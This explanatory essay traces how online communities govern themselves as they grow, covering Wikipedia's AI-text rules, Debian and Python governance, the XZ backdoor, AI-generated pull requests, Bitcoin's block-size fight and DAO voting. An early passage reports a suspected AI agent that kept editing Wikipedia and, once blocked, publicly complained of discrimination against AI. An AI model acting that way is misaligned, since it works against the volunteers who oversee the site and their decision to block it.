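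English Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-generated text in stages. In 2023 editors considered a ban too harsh. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it contained clear signs of unreviewed AI output, such as a chatbot's reply to its user. A guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch followed on 24 November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles.

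In early March 2026 a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. After editors blocked it, the agent published posts complaining of discrimination against AI, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Ilyas Lebleu, who helped found a volunteer group that cleans up AI text, proposed a broader rule. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026).

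Editors adopted the rule on 20 March by 40 votes to 2, according to Quartz. It prohibits using large language models "to generate or rewrite article content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still use AI to polish their own writing if it adds no content, and to help translate articles from other languages if they know the original language well enough to check the translation. About 40 people, roughly one in a thousand active editors, made this decision for an edition with tens of thousands of them. But the vote also shows that Wikipedia's rules can still change quickly when experienced editors agree, since the new guideline replaced one only four months old.

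Enforcing the rule is harder. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that some people naturally write like a chatbot, so the rule tells editors not to reject text for its style alone. A high score from an AI detector doesn't justify immediate deletion either, but detectors can help find suspicious text. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports students who edit Wikipedia, ran one on years of past student work and got no hits from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But an instructor found that some of the text it flagged in her students' drafts had already been in the articles they were editing. A strict reviewer could easily have blamed the wrong person, most likely a newcomer.

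### Is it still good, and still open?

The best-known test of Wikipedia's quality, a comparison by the journal *Nature* in 2005, found about four inaccuracies in a typical science article, against three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It predates the peak in editors and the anti-vandalism bots, so it can't show how good the articles were afterwards. Later evidence is favourable but less direct. Halfaker and colleagues cite studies which found that vandalism stayed visible for less and less time, and they accept that quality would probably have suffered without anti-vandalism tools. The number of active editors also stopped falling in the mid-2010s, and Wikipedia is still among the ten most visited websites.

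Wikipedia's openness held up less well. Anyone can still edit, but well-meaning newcomers who joined in 2007 were less than half as likely to stay as those who joined in 2006. The small group that remained has kept the encyclopedia going, which fits Olson's exception for members who care enough to do far more than their share. But with fewer editors, there are fewer people to check a growing volume of AI text.

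New editors may become scarcer too. Wales said in June that visits by humans had fallen by 8% while AI companies' bots sent more requests, and called the drop significant but not catastrophic. Wikipedia runs on donations, so losing visitors does not directly cut its income. But it recruits its editors from its readers, and people who get its facts from a chatbot don't see the option to edit.

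## Who decides in an open-source project that millions depend on?

Wikipedia publishes a stranger's edit before checking it, while open-source projects usually check first, because one bad line can crash every computer that runs the program. Anyone can propose a change, but it takes effect only when somebody with the right to merge it (add it to the official version) agrees.

At first, the founder usually decides. Linus Torvalds decided what went into Linux, and Guido van Rossum, who released the programming language Python in 1991, held the half-joking title of "benevolent dictator for life". Contributors gain influence by sending good changes. After a while the founder checks their work less closely, asks them to review other people's, and may let them merge changes themselves.

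The main check on a founder is the licence, which lets anyone fork the project, meaning copy the code and develop it separately. A fork starts without the project's name, website or users, so it succeeds only if enough contributors join it. In late 2014 leading contributors to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, forked it because they were unhappy with Joyent, the company in charge. Within a year the two versions had merged under an independent foundation, and Joyent had lost control. Forking protects contributors far better than users, most of whom could copy the code but not maintain it.

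### Debian writes a constitution

Debian is an operating system built around Linux. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) traces the project's first 13 years through 48 interviews and more than 17,000 mailing-list messages. Debian's founder listened to contributors but had the final say, and in 1996 he passed the leadership to a trusted colleague without a vote. The new leader began calling himself president and started several projects to manage Debian's growth. Members objected and persuaded him to withdraw from an election he had proposed. They had no rule for removing him, but he understood that if he led where people would not follow, "they would just walk off".

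The third leader promised to be less directive and organised the drafting of a constitution. Debian (1998) announced its adoption that December, with 86 valid votes, nearly all in favour. O'Mahony and Ferraro say that 357 developers ratified it, which may be the number entitled to vote. From the start, Debian's members could recall the leader and override the leader's decisions. Debian (2022) divides power in the current version as follows:

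1. The developers, Debian's members, elect a leader every year. They can override the leader by a simple majority and amend the constitution by three to one.
2. The leader makes urgent decisions and those for which nobody else is responsible.
3. A Technical Committee of up to eight settles technical disputes. It can overrule a developer's decision about that developer's own work, but only by three to one.
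4. Delegates decide who becomes a developer. The leader can replace them but not reverse their decisions, which makes it harder for a leader to pick the voters.
5. A secretary runs the votes and settles disputes about what the constitution means.

Voters rank the options, which always include "None of the above". An option stays in the count only if more voters rank it above "None of the above" than below, and if the number ranking it above is at least one and a half times the square root of the number of developers. That minimum is 48 votes with 1,000 developers and 95 with 4,000, so it only doubles when membership quadruples.

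The secretary then compares the remaining options in pairs, and an option that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no option does, as when, among 100 voters, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 52 to 48. The secretary then drops the weakest result, C's win over A, and A wins because it has no other defeat. Because the options are compared in pairs, two similar candidates don't ruin each other's chances, as they can when each voter picks only one name.

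The constitution also contains a limit that would be unusual in a company: "Nothing in this constitution imposes an obligation on anyone to do work". Debian's leader, whom the members can stop, therefore cannot order a volunteer to fix a bug.

Debian is fairly good evidence against a strong version of Michels's iron law of oligarchy. It had nine leaders in 13 years, and when some members tried to recall one in 2006, they used the formal procedure and lost. O'Mahony and Ferraro found that members never elected a candidate who promised a hands-off approach. Between 1999 and 2006, the share of candidates' platforms devoted to organisational matters rose from 37% to 73%. But turnout fell from 51–60% in the early elections to 43% later, and some important posts, such as release coordinator, had no fixed term.

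The study also compared the people in leading posts in 2003 with other developers. The leaders maintained about as many packages (units of software), but theirs had many more users. They had met an average of 43 other developers in person, against about 9 for developers in general. O'Mahony and Ferraro conclude that members reward people who build the organisation as well as those who write good code. This may be right, but the leadership team seems to have had only eight people, too few for a statistical model with seven variables. Voters had elected only one of them, the project leader. Others held appointed posts, and may have got them because the people choosing already knew them.

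### Python replaces its founder

Python's developers discuss major changes through numbered Python Enhancement Proposals, or PEPs. Van Rossum accepted or rejected each one, or chose someone else to decide. In 2018 he backed PEP 572, which let programmers store a value inside a longer expression. *Python post-Guido* (Edge, 2018) describes enormous discussions on two mailing lists and two polls that went against the idea. Many participants had not read the proposal or the earlier replies, and repeated arguments that its supporters had already answered.

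Van Rossum accepted the proposal and then resigned on 12 July. "I don't ever want to have to fight so hard for a PEP", he wrote, as quoted by Hardy (2018) in *Transfer of power*. Neil Schemenauer, another developer, told the mailing list that posting a half-baked comment was too easy compared with the effort it took everyone else to read it. If 300 people each spend a minute on a comment that took two minutes to write, they spend five hours in total. Commenting was easy enough to wear out an expert several years before AI could write the comments.

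Van Rossum named no successor, so the core developers, who could merge changes, had to choose a system of governance themselves. They considered seven proposals, including a single elected leader, a trio and a set of working groups. Python's *PEP 8013* would have given the final say to a council closed to core developers. *PEP 8016* (2018), which proposed a five-member elected council, was meant to "be boring" and borrowed many of its details from Django, another open-source project.

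*Python governance vote (December 2018)* (Durbin, 2018) reports that 62 of 94 eligible developers voted. The elected council won, beating the working groups by 40 to 22, the trio by 37 to 20, the single leader by 44 to 15 and the outsiders by 55 to 6. The outsiders' council beat "Further discussion" by only 32 to 29. In snarky.ca's *An update on Python's governance*, core developer Brett Cannon guessed that the elected council was most people's second or third choice. The published ballots partly support this. They show that 29 voters ranked it second or third, but 17 ranked it alone in first place, more than any rival.

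Under Python's *PEP 13* (2018), the core team elects a new council after each major release, and at most two of the five members may work for the same employer. The team can remove a member or the whole council by a two-thirds vote. New core developers also need a two-thirds vote, and the council can veto them. Talk Python reports that major decisions were on hold from July 2018 until early 2019. The first council included van Rossum, who now had one vote in five.

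*PEP 8107* (Durbin, 2025) reports that 74 of 106 eligible developers voted in the latest election. Only six people stood for the five seats, so voters had little choice. Python doesn't limit how long someone may serve, but for now its difficulty seems to be finding people who want the job.

### Users without a vote

Neither Python nor Debian lets ordinary users vote, although Python has millions of them. The people who vote must also carry out most of the decisions. A vote open to all users would also be hard to protect from people who register many times. Debian can count its voters because it checks who they are. Since 2000, anyone joining has had to meet an existing member, who looks at their identity document and signs their cryptographic key.

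Users can still make requests, and these grow with the number of users, while the number of people doing the work may not. The best-known example is OpenSSL, which encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. When researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the software, in April 2014, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Several technology companies stood to lose more than another developer would have cost, and Olson's theory predicts that a member with such a large stake will pay alone. Yet they began to contribute only after the flaw became public, perhaps because each had assumed that somebody was already looking after the software.

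XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools included in most Linux systems, depended largely on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful changes. The next year, accounts with little other history complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Investigators later suspected that Jia Tan and the complaining accounts were part of the same operation. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing releases.

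Two releases in early 2024 contained a back door that could have let its owner take over many of the machines that ran them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then the releases had reached test versions of several Linux systems, including Debian's, but few computers in everyday use.

The project had followed the usual rule that a contributor earns the right to merge changes after two years of good work. The rule relies on people valuing their reputations too much to throw them away, and Brennan and Pettit argue that even people who use pseudonyms do. Jia Tan seems to have built a reputation in order to use it once, risking the loss of a false name for possible access to an enormous number of computers.

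Debian had foreseen this kind of infiltrator. In *Managing the Boundary of an 'Open' Project*, O'Mahony and Ferraro connect its membership checks with fear of people who join to plant back doors. But those checks apply only to Debian's own developers, and much of its software comes from outside projects like XZ, which may have no such checks. Even if XZ had checked identities, the attackers might only have had to find someone with a convincing passport. Requiring a second person to review each release would be a stronger safeguard, but a project with one tired maintainer has nobody else to do the review.

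### Contributions written by AI

On the code-hosting site GitHub, a proposed change is called a pull request. AI tools can now produce one in seconds, but GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) says that reviewing one takes no less work than before. Newcomers are only part of the problem, because one person can now send far more pull requests. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes contributors to Apache DataFusion, a data-processing project, who opened more than ten in a day. His review comments often got replies within minutes that looked like unedited AI output.

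Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors want the credit. GitHub displays people's contributions on their profiles, and recruiters look at them. A merged change used to be decent evidence of skill and interest in a project, but, as Goodhart's law predicts, it became weaker evidence once job seekers could get an AI model to find a project, a flaw and a fix.

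Projects have responded in different ways. By November 2026, the online catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that ban AI-generated contributions, including the browser engine Servo. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, began taking contributions by invitation, and curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, stopped paying bounties for security reports. DataFusion limited how many pull requests a person can have open.

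GitHub has built similar limits into the site, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). Since February, projects can turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people authorised to change the code. In June GitHub added an optional cap on open pull requests from everyone else, with exemptions for trusted contributors. Later that month it let projects stop outsiders from reporting problems in the issue tracker. One critic called the February change "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) because it would keep new members out. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions.

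The evidence that these limits work is thin. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers who like them. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said they had made his team want to review pull requests again. GitHub also reports that merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million. That figure counts only accepted changes, so it doesn't measure how much poor work maintainers reject.

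*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) counted pull requests that maintainers had labelled as AI slop, meaning low-quality generated work. The number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. GitHub's cap arrived in June, so it can't explain why the rise stopped, though it may have reduced slop afterwards. The number may also have fallen because maintainers grew tired of labelling or found AI code harder to recognise. Maintainers usually closed these requests within three days. Most gave no reason, and some of those who did relied on intuition, such as "looks AI to me". Only 14% of the contributors had disclosed that they used AI. Honest beginners could easily end up among the rejected, as they can on Wikipedia.

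Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, offers a more selective approach with a system called Vouch. A newcomer can contribute only after an existing contributor vouches for them (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). Contributors can also denounce someone, which blocks that person, and each project decides how to use these powers. Projects can share their lists of vouched and denounced people, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Sharing would save newcomers from starting again at every project, but one careless sponsor or unfair denunciation could then affect many projects.

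Vouching restores some of the effort that joining used to take, since a stranger has to persuade a person before sending code. It would probably stop most mass submissions, but Collin would surely have vouched for Jia Tan. Chiang (2026) makes the same objection to the wider set of limits in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. The limits reduce the number of submissions, but the malicious releases in both XZ and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, came from accounts that projects already trusted.

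GitHub plans to let contributors exceed its cap automatically based on signals such as account age or an earlier merged change. These signals are easy to check but may also be easy to satisfy. Neil describes a contributor whose account had been almost inactive from late 2018 until a few weeks earlier. A rule based on age alone would have treated that person as trustworthy.

Lamb relies on his own judgement instead. He used to prioritise new contributors, because his projects needed programmers and he saw teaching them as an investment. He now plans to spend his reviewing time on people who actually use the software, and thinks beginners can learn more quickly from AI tools than from overworked maintainers. That may be true of programming, but the founders of these projects also used review to find out whom they could trust with the right to merge, and they can't find that out about a beginner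 who learns alone.

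## What happened to crypto's rules when money and the public arrived?

Debian can give each developer one vote because it checks who its developers are. Satoshi Nakamoto wanted a majority to settle disputes among people nobody could identify. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008), which announced Bitcoin to a cryptography mailing list, promised a currency that had no mint or other trusted parties and let its users stay anonymous.

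The main obstacle was double-spending. A digital coin is only data, so its owner can send the same coin to two people, and someone has to determine which payment came first. In Bitcoin, participants called miners collect recent payments into batches called blocks and add them to a shared record. If two versions of the record exist, the majority's version counts.

Bitcoin miners vote with computing power. Nakamoto explained in *Bitcoin*, the paper that sets out the design, that one vote per internet address would have let anyone with many addresses outvote everyone else. A miner's computer combines the new block with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a function whose output looks random. The block is valid only if the output starts with enough zeros, so the computer tries one number after another. Someone who makes 1% of the network's guesses adds about 1% of the blocks. The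 software regularly adjusts the difficulty so that a new block takes about ten minutes however many machines take part.

Nakamoto called this "essentially one-CPU-one-vote" (a CPU is a computer's main processor). Sybil attacks fail because a computer can't make more guesses by using a thousand false names.

To take back a payment, an attacker has to build an alternative record in secret and overtake the honest miners. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with 10% of the computing power has less than a 0.1% chance of doing so once five more blocks have followed the payment. Against an attacker with 45%, the recipient would have to wait for 340 blocks, or more than two days, for the chance to fall that low. An attacker with over half will always succeed eventually. Nakamoto thought that such an attacker would still earn more by mining honestly, because an attack would undermine the value of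 the attacker's own coins. The penalty S in the inequality g < q × S would then fall on the attacker even if nobody had identified them.

### From home computers to pools

As Bitcoin's price rose, miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards and then to chips that can only do Bitcoin's calculation, millions of times faster than a home computer. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues, for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2025) puts the largest manufacturer's share of the market for these machines at 82% and the top three's at over 99%.

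Rising competition also made income unpredictable. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the network's power would find a block about once every two years. Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the rewards according to the work each does. The pool's operator sends every member the block to work on, so it chooses which payments to include without owning the machines. Foundry, the largest pool operator, does no mining of its own, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026).

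Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, a live table run by the mining company Luxor, covers about a week of blocks at a time. In one recent week, Foundry found 26.6% of blocks, AntPool 21.0%, F2Pool 16.4% and ViaBTC 9.8%, about 74% in total. Concentration has not risen steadily. According to b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), the top two pools had a combined share of less than 30% in May 2017 and more than 55% in December 2023.

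These figures may understate the problem. Several smaller pools send their members blocks that look almost the same as AntPool's, so b10c suspects that they pass on AntPool's work under their own names. If these pools and AntPool are counted as one operator, six operators produced over 95% of blocks in April 2025. If the same pools still do this, AntPool's share in the recent week was about 32%, and AntPool and Foundry together chose the contents of 58% of blocks.

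The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that this is less dangerous than it looks. An outsider would need about $11 billion of machines to attack the network, and miners can leave a misbehaving pool almost instantly. In 2014 a pool called GHash.io briefly reached about half of the network's computing power. Some of its members left, and the operator promised to stay below 40%. Miners would probably have less reason to leave a pool that quietly left out certain people's payments, since this would barely affect their income. Letting miners choose which payments to include would address this problem more directly. OCEAN, a pool that allows this, has grown from under 1% of the network in April 2025 to 2.9%.

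### Who could change Bitcoin's rules?

Nakamoto assumed that Bitcoin's users would also mine it, so the paper did not need to specify which group decided the rules. By 2015 most users did not mine, and the outcome of a dispute about block size depended on which group had that power.

In 2010 Nakamoto limited blocks to one megabyte, which left room for roughly three to seven payments a second worldwide. As blocks filled up, users had to offer higher fees to get payments included. One camp wanted larger blocks. Its leaders included Gavin Andresen, who had succeeded Nakamoto as lead developer, and in August 2015 he and Mike Hearn released software that would have allowed eight-megabyte blocks. They could point out that the title of Nakamoto's paper described Bitcoin as a "cash system", and few people will use cash that costs several dollars to spend.

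Most developers of Bitcoin Core, the software that most users ran, opposed a larger block limit. Full one-megabyte blocks add about 53 gigabytes a year to the record, and eight-megabyte blocks would add 420. Anyone who wants to check for themselves that miners are following the rules has to download and verify all of it. If that became too expensive, users would have to trust companies to check for them, which Bitcoin was supposed to make unnecessary. A larger limit also required a hard fork, a change that older software rejects, so the network splits in two unless everybody switches.

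Core's developers proposed Segregated Witness, or SegWit, which moved payment signatures into a part of the block that the old limit did not count. Older software would still accept such blocks. But SegWit needed the support of miners producing 95% of blocks, and in spring 2017 it had about 30%, according to an organiser's email that Carvalho (2017) quotes in *Segwit2x Final Steps*.

Barry Silbert, whose investment firm had stakes in many Bitcoin companies, brokered a compromise called the New York Agreement, announced on 23 May 2017. Miners would activate SegWit at a lower threshold of support, and the limit would double to two megabytes within six months. More than 50 companies signed, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'*. CryptoCoinsNews's *Bitcoin scaling agreement officially met* reports that they claimed 83.3% of mining power and 20.5 million Bitcoin wallets.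 When a subscriber to the developers' mailing list questioned the terms, Zander (2017), in *Barry Silbert segwit agreement*, asked whether anyone wanted another conference "where all the important people are present". But the Bitcoin Core project and most ordinary users had not agreed to the deal.

Some users were already preparing to act without the miners by having their computers reject, from 1 August, any block whose miner did not signal support for SegWit. According to the Bitcoin news site Atlas21, the developer Luke Dashjr held that users' opinions were what mattered and that miners would have to adapt. By June, miners with over 80% of mining power were marking their blocks "NYA" for the agreement, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Miners Are Signaling Support for the New York Agreement* (2017). SegWit took effect in August, which could have been because of the companies' deal,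 the users' ultimatum or both. That month, the most determined supporters of large blocks left to start Bitcoin Cash, a separate currency with eight-megabyte blocks.

The doubling never happened. F2Pool stopped signalling support in October, and on 8 November the organisers gave up, writing that they had not built "sufficient consensus", as quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *NO2X*. Miners with 83% of the computing power had backed the plan, but they would still have had to sell the newly created coins they earned, and Core's users would not have recognised coins from an oversized block. Traders on one exchange could already buy claims on the future two-megabyte currency, and they valued it at a fraction of the existing one.

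This was not simply a victory for majority rule, because one person can run thousands of copies of the software, so nobody could count the users. The people whose refusal mattered were probably those with enough money in Bitcoin to move its price. Users also paid for the result through higher fees, which briefly averaged more than $50 that December. The week after the cancellation, Smith (2017) told another subscriber in the mailing-list thread *Segwit2x Final Steps* that Bitcoin had become a store of value and was not for buying coffee, and that anyone who wanted a currency should try Bitcoin Cash.

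### The DAO

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2015, can store and run programs that receive and pay out money automatically. In spring 2016 more than 10,000 people put about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth some $150 million, into a program called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". The investors were to vote on which projects to fund. Under the terms, the program's code took precedence over any description of it.

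Investors in the DAO could withdraw their share, but its program sent the money before it reduced the investor's balance. An investor could collect the payment with another program that immediately requested a second withdrawal while the balance was unchanged. With a balance of 100, ten such requests would take out 1,000. On 17 June somebody used this flaw to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The DAO's rules held the money in a new fund for about four weeks, so whoever took it could not spend it yet.

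Ethereum's developers used that time to write a hard fork that would move the money to a new program, from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll weighted by people's holdings, about 87% of votes favoured this, but holders of only about 5.5% of all ether took part. Most of the network switched to the new software on 20 July. Some people refused and kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, in which the drainer kept the money.

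Ethereum's website had advertised applications that run "exactly as programmed", free from interference. Opponents of the reversal argued that The DAO had done exactly that, and that if developers could cancel one unwelcome result, governments and big investors would soon ask them to cancel others. Some supporters of the reversal had invested in The DAO. Supporters answered that nobody had intended the withdrawals, and that no one had to install the new software. They also worried about leaving over 4% of all ether with a thief, because Ethereum planned to replace mining with a system in which ether holders would secure the network.

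Ethereum's reversal clearly broke a promise if the founding rule was that nobody may interfere with a program's results. It did not break the rule that Bitcoin's users relied on to stop the two-megabyte plan, that a change takes effect only for those who choose to run it. Bitcoin also had a reversal, in August 2010, after a bug let someone create 184 billion bitcoins. Nakamoto published a fix within hours, miners abandoned the faulty record, and hardly anybody objected. But that bug had broken Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins, whereas Ethereum had worked correctly and only The DAO's program was faulty.

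So far, the precedent has proved weaker than opponents feared. In November 2017 another faulty program froze about 514,000 ether belonging to users of Parity's digital wallets. The loss was larger in dollars than the DAO theft but a much smaller share of all ether. In a 2018 poll weighted by ether, a majority voted against a rescue, and the money is still frozen.

### One token, one vote

Many later projects copied The DAO's idea, and people now call any such organisation a DAO. Members usually vote on spending and on changes to the project's software with tokens that anyone can buy. As with computing power in Bitcoin, splitting 1,000 tokens among 1,000 accounts still gives the holder 1,000 votes, so the organisation does not need to know who its members are. Holders can also choose a delegate to vote on their behalf.

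Few of the tokens in a typical DAO are used to vote. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 DAOs, and in the median one, the votes cast on recent proposals equalled 4.3% of all tokens. The largest delegate typically held 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98%. Many DAOs also have a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a valid decision, which is meant to show that the decision has broad support. In 38 of the DAOs, the delegated votes were enough to reach the quorum, and in 24 of those the largest delegate could reach it alone. A proposal there still needs enough votes in favour, and other delegates can oppose it, but reaching the quorum does not show broad support.

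Madhwal and colleagues compared 28 DAOs and found that those with more valuable tokens had more holders and more delegates, but their votes were not detectably less concentrated. With so few DAOs, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The low turnout is partly due to safeguards. Many DAOs make holders register their tokens before they can vote, partly to stop tokens in the organisation's own treasury from counting. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that in 32 of the 36 DAOs that require this, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. At Uniswap, a program for exchanging cryptocurrencies, 63% of all tokens were eligible but only 19% were registered. At UMA, whose token holders settle disputed bets on Polymarket, 27% were registered. In 15 DAOs, people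 must also lock up their tokens for a fixed period to vote, so they cannot sell if the price falls. Despite the registration requirement, six DAOs had allowed the registration of treasury tokens, or of tokens that employees and others had not yet fully earned.

Olson's argument about large groups explains why people don't bother to vote. Someone with $500 of tokens has almost no chance of changing the result, yet pays the same fee and needs the same time to study a proposal as someone with $5 million. That leaves decisions to insiders and large investors. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports an analysis of 872 DAOs. In 7.5% of them, project owners, developers and other insiders had enough votes, on average, to decide matters alone. The paper also cites research finding that people who managed proposals earned 9.5% more than the market by trading on inside information.

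If anyone can buy votes in a crypto project, an attacker can get them with borrowed money. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds, used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, and approved a proposal that emptied its funds. Users lost about $180 million. A waiting period between acquiring tokens and voting with them would have prevented this, but it would also have made honest newcomers wait to vote.

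Some designers hoped to limit the power of the rich by giving each person votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens would have 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone with 100 tokens. But an owner who puts one token in each of 10,000 accounts has 10,000 votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed past votes in five large DAOs under this rule. On Uniswap, the average cost of outvoting the honest side fell to about $75,000, roughly 4,000 times less than with one vote per token. More opponents might vote during a real attack, but they would have to make up a very large difference.

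### Matching gifts

Square roots also underlie quadratic funding, a method for dividing a pool of donated money among projects that benefit many people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). Each project receives its donors' gifts plus a match:

match = (sum of the square roots of the gifts)² − sum of the gifts

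If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the match is 100² − 100 = $9,900. If one person gives $100, the match is 10² − 100 = 0. A project therefore gets a larger match when the same total comes from many small donors rather than one large one.

The formula addresses free riding. Suppose that each extra dollar spent on a piece of software is worth 2 cents to each of its 100 users. The users gain $2 in total, but none of them would give a dollar to get back 2 cents. Under quadratic funding, once each user has given $1, an extra cent from any of them raises the project's total by about a dollar. That is worth 2 cents to the giver, twice what they gave.

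Its weakness is that someone with $100 can split it among 100 false accounts and collect the $9,900 match meant for 100 supporters. In practice the pool is limited, and organisers scale down every match when the total exceeds it. Suppose the pool holds $10,000 and the only other project has 100 genuine donors giving $1 each. Each project then gets $5,000, so the cheat takes nearly half of what the honest project would have received.

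Quadratic funding's inventors recommended checking identities, auditing small groups that attract large matches, and imposing penalties much larger than the fraud to make up for the cheats who escape. The last recommendation uses Becker's reasoning about crime. But the main user of quadratic funding, Gitcoin, which has run rounds for open-source software since 2019, often knows donors only by their account addresses. It can exclude an account or withhold its match, but it cannot easily fine the person behind it.

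Gitcoin therefore concentrated on making false accounts more expensive. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), its Passport system required users to connect one or more social media accounts and pay some tokens, and Gitcoin's managers also chose which projects could take part. Genuine donors gave up some privacy and money, and people without a suitable online history had more trouble proving they were real. There is little evidence on how many people this put off or how much fraud it prevented.

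A fee alone would be a poor defence. The cheat in the example gains about $50 per false account, so a $10 fee would still leave a profit of $40 on each while driving away most people who wanted to give $1. Asking for an old, active social media account works better, because many genuine users already have one and a cheat has to build or buy a hundred. The example is simplified, but any check has to burden a cheat more than a small donor.

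Identity checks cannot stop real people from cooperating to exploit the formula. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyses project owners who swap gifts. If two owners each give $100 to their own project, neither gets a match. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project gets a match of $100. If ten owners each split $100 evenly across all ten projects, each project gets a match of $900. The owners have to trust each other, since one who gives $50 and gets nothing back loses that money, but a small group of friends can have that trust.

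Gitcoin later reduced the match for projects whose donors tend to support the same things, which makes swapping less profitable. The inventors had warned that preventing collusion can conflict with building communities. Under the newer formula, a close group of programmers who all use and pay for the same tools gets a smaller match than the same number of unconnected donors, even if none of them has cheated.

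## Is growth itself the cause?

Each history so far follows one community, or a handful, through years when several things changed at once, so it can't show how Wikipedia would have fared in 2007 with fewer newcomers, or Bitcoin in 2017 with less money. Researchers can partly separate these causes by comparing many communities that use the same software but differ in size, or by studying communities that grew suddenly because of an outside decision. Most of this work covers discussion groups, games and fan wikis, where hardly anyone earns money by taking part, so it mainly tests the effect of the number of participants.

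### Do larger communities write more rules?

In *Governing online goods*, Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022) compared communities on Reddit with amateur-run servers for two online games, Minecraft and World of Warcraft. They report a total of 80,296 communities, although their counts for the three platforms add up to 77,362.

| Platform | Communities | Median members | Median age | What the researchers counted | Median count |
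|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 67,462 | 65 | 30 months | Written rules | 7 |
| Minecraft | 9,855 | 4 | 2 months | Governance plugins | 7 |
| World of Warcraft | 45 | Unknown | 86 months | Written rules | 81 |

A governance plugin is an add-on program that enforces a policy, for example by limiting who may join a server. Frey and colleagues used these plugins as a stand-in for written rules because Minecraft players rarely write rules down.

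They predicted these counts with negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely. For Reddit, the part of the model that concerns size is

ln(expected number of rules) = 0.064 × ln(number of members) + other terms

The other terms cover a community's age and activity, and how each of these combines with size. Assuming natural logarithms and ignoring the combinations, a community with ten times as many members has about 16% more rules (10^0.064 ≈ 1.16). The largest Reddit community in the sample had 2.8 million members, about 43,000 times the median, but based on size alone it would have only about twice as many rules as a community of median size. On the same assumptions, ten times as many players on Minecraft was associated with about 90% more plugins. Extra players use up a server's limited memory and bandwidth, which may explain the steeper rise.

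Larger communities do have more rules, but size explains little of the variation between communities. R-squared, the share of variation a model accounts for, ranged from 0.07 to 0.17. A forum about drugs or self-harm, for example, may need explicit rules at any size.

Frey and colleagues describe themselves as "deliberately non-committal" about cause. They think growth probably creates problems that call for rules, and that clear rules probably also help a community grow. Their study compares different communities, so it cannot show whether any one of them added rules as it grew. More than four-fifths of the written rules stated an expectation without naming a penalty, so most of this formalisation consists of writing norms down.

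The same pattern appears on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. A server's size strongly predicts how developed its rules are, according to *Federating Governance* (2026). Rules against harassment, hate speech and illegal content dominate on servers of every size, but larger servers also have rules on a wider range of other topics.

Counting rules doesn't show why people wrote them. To find out, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 40 leaders of 34 communities in 2022 for *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2026). The communities were on Reddit, on the wiki host Fandom and in the Fediverse, the wider network to which Mastodon belongs. Few leaders had written their first rules from scratch. Most looked for a template in another community, and some Fediverse leaders copied the complete rules of Mastodon's best-known server and never changed them.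 One reason for copying was that servers can block one another, and familiar rules reassured other administrators. A server can therefore have a full set of rules before it has any members, which may be one reason size predicts so little.

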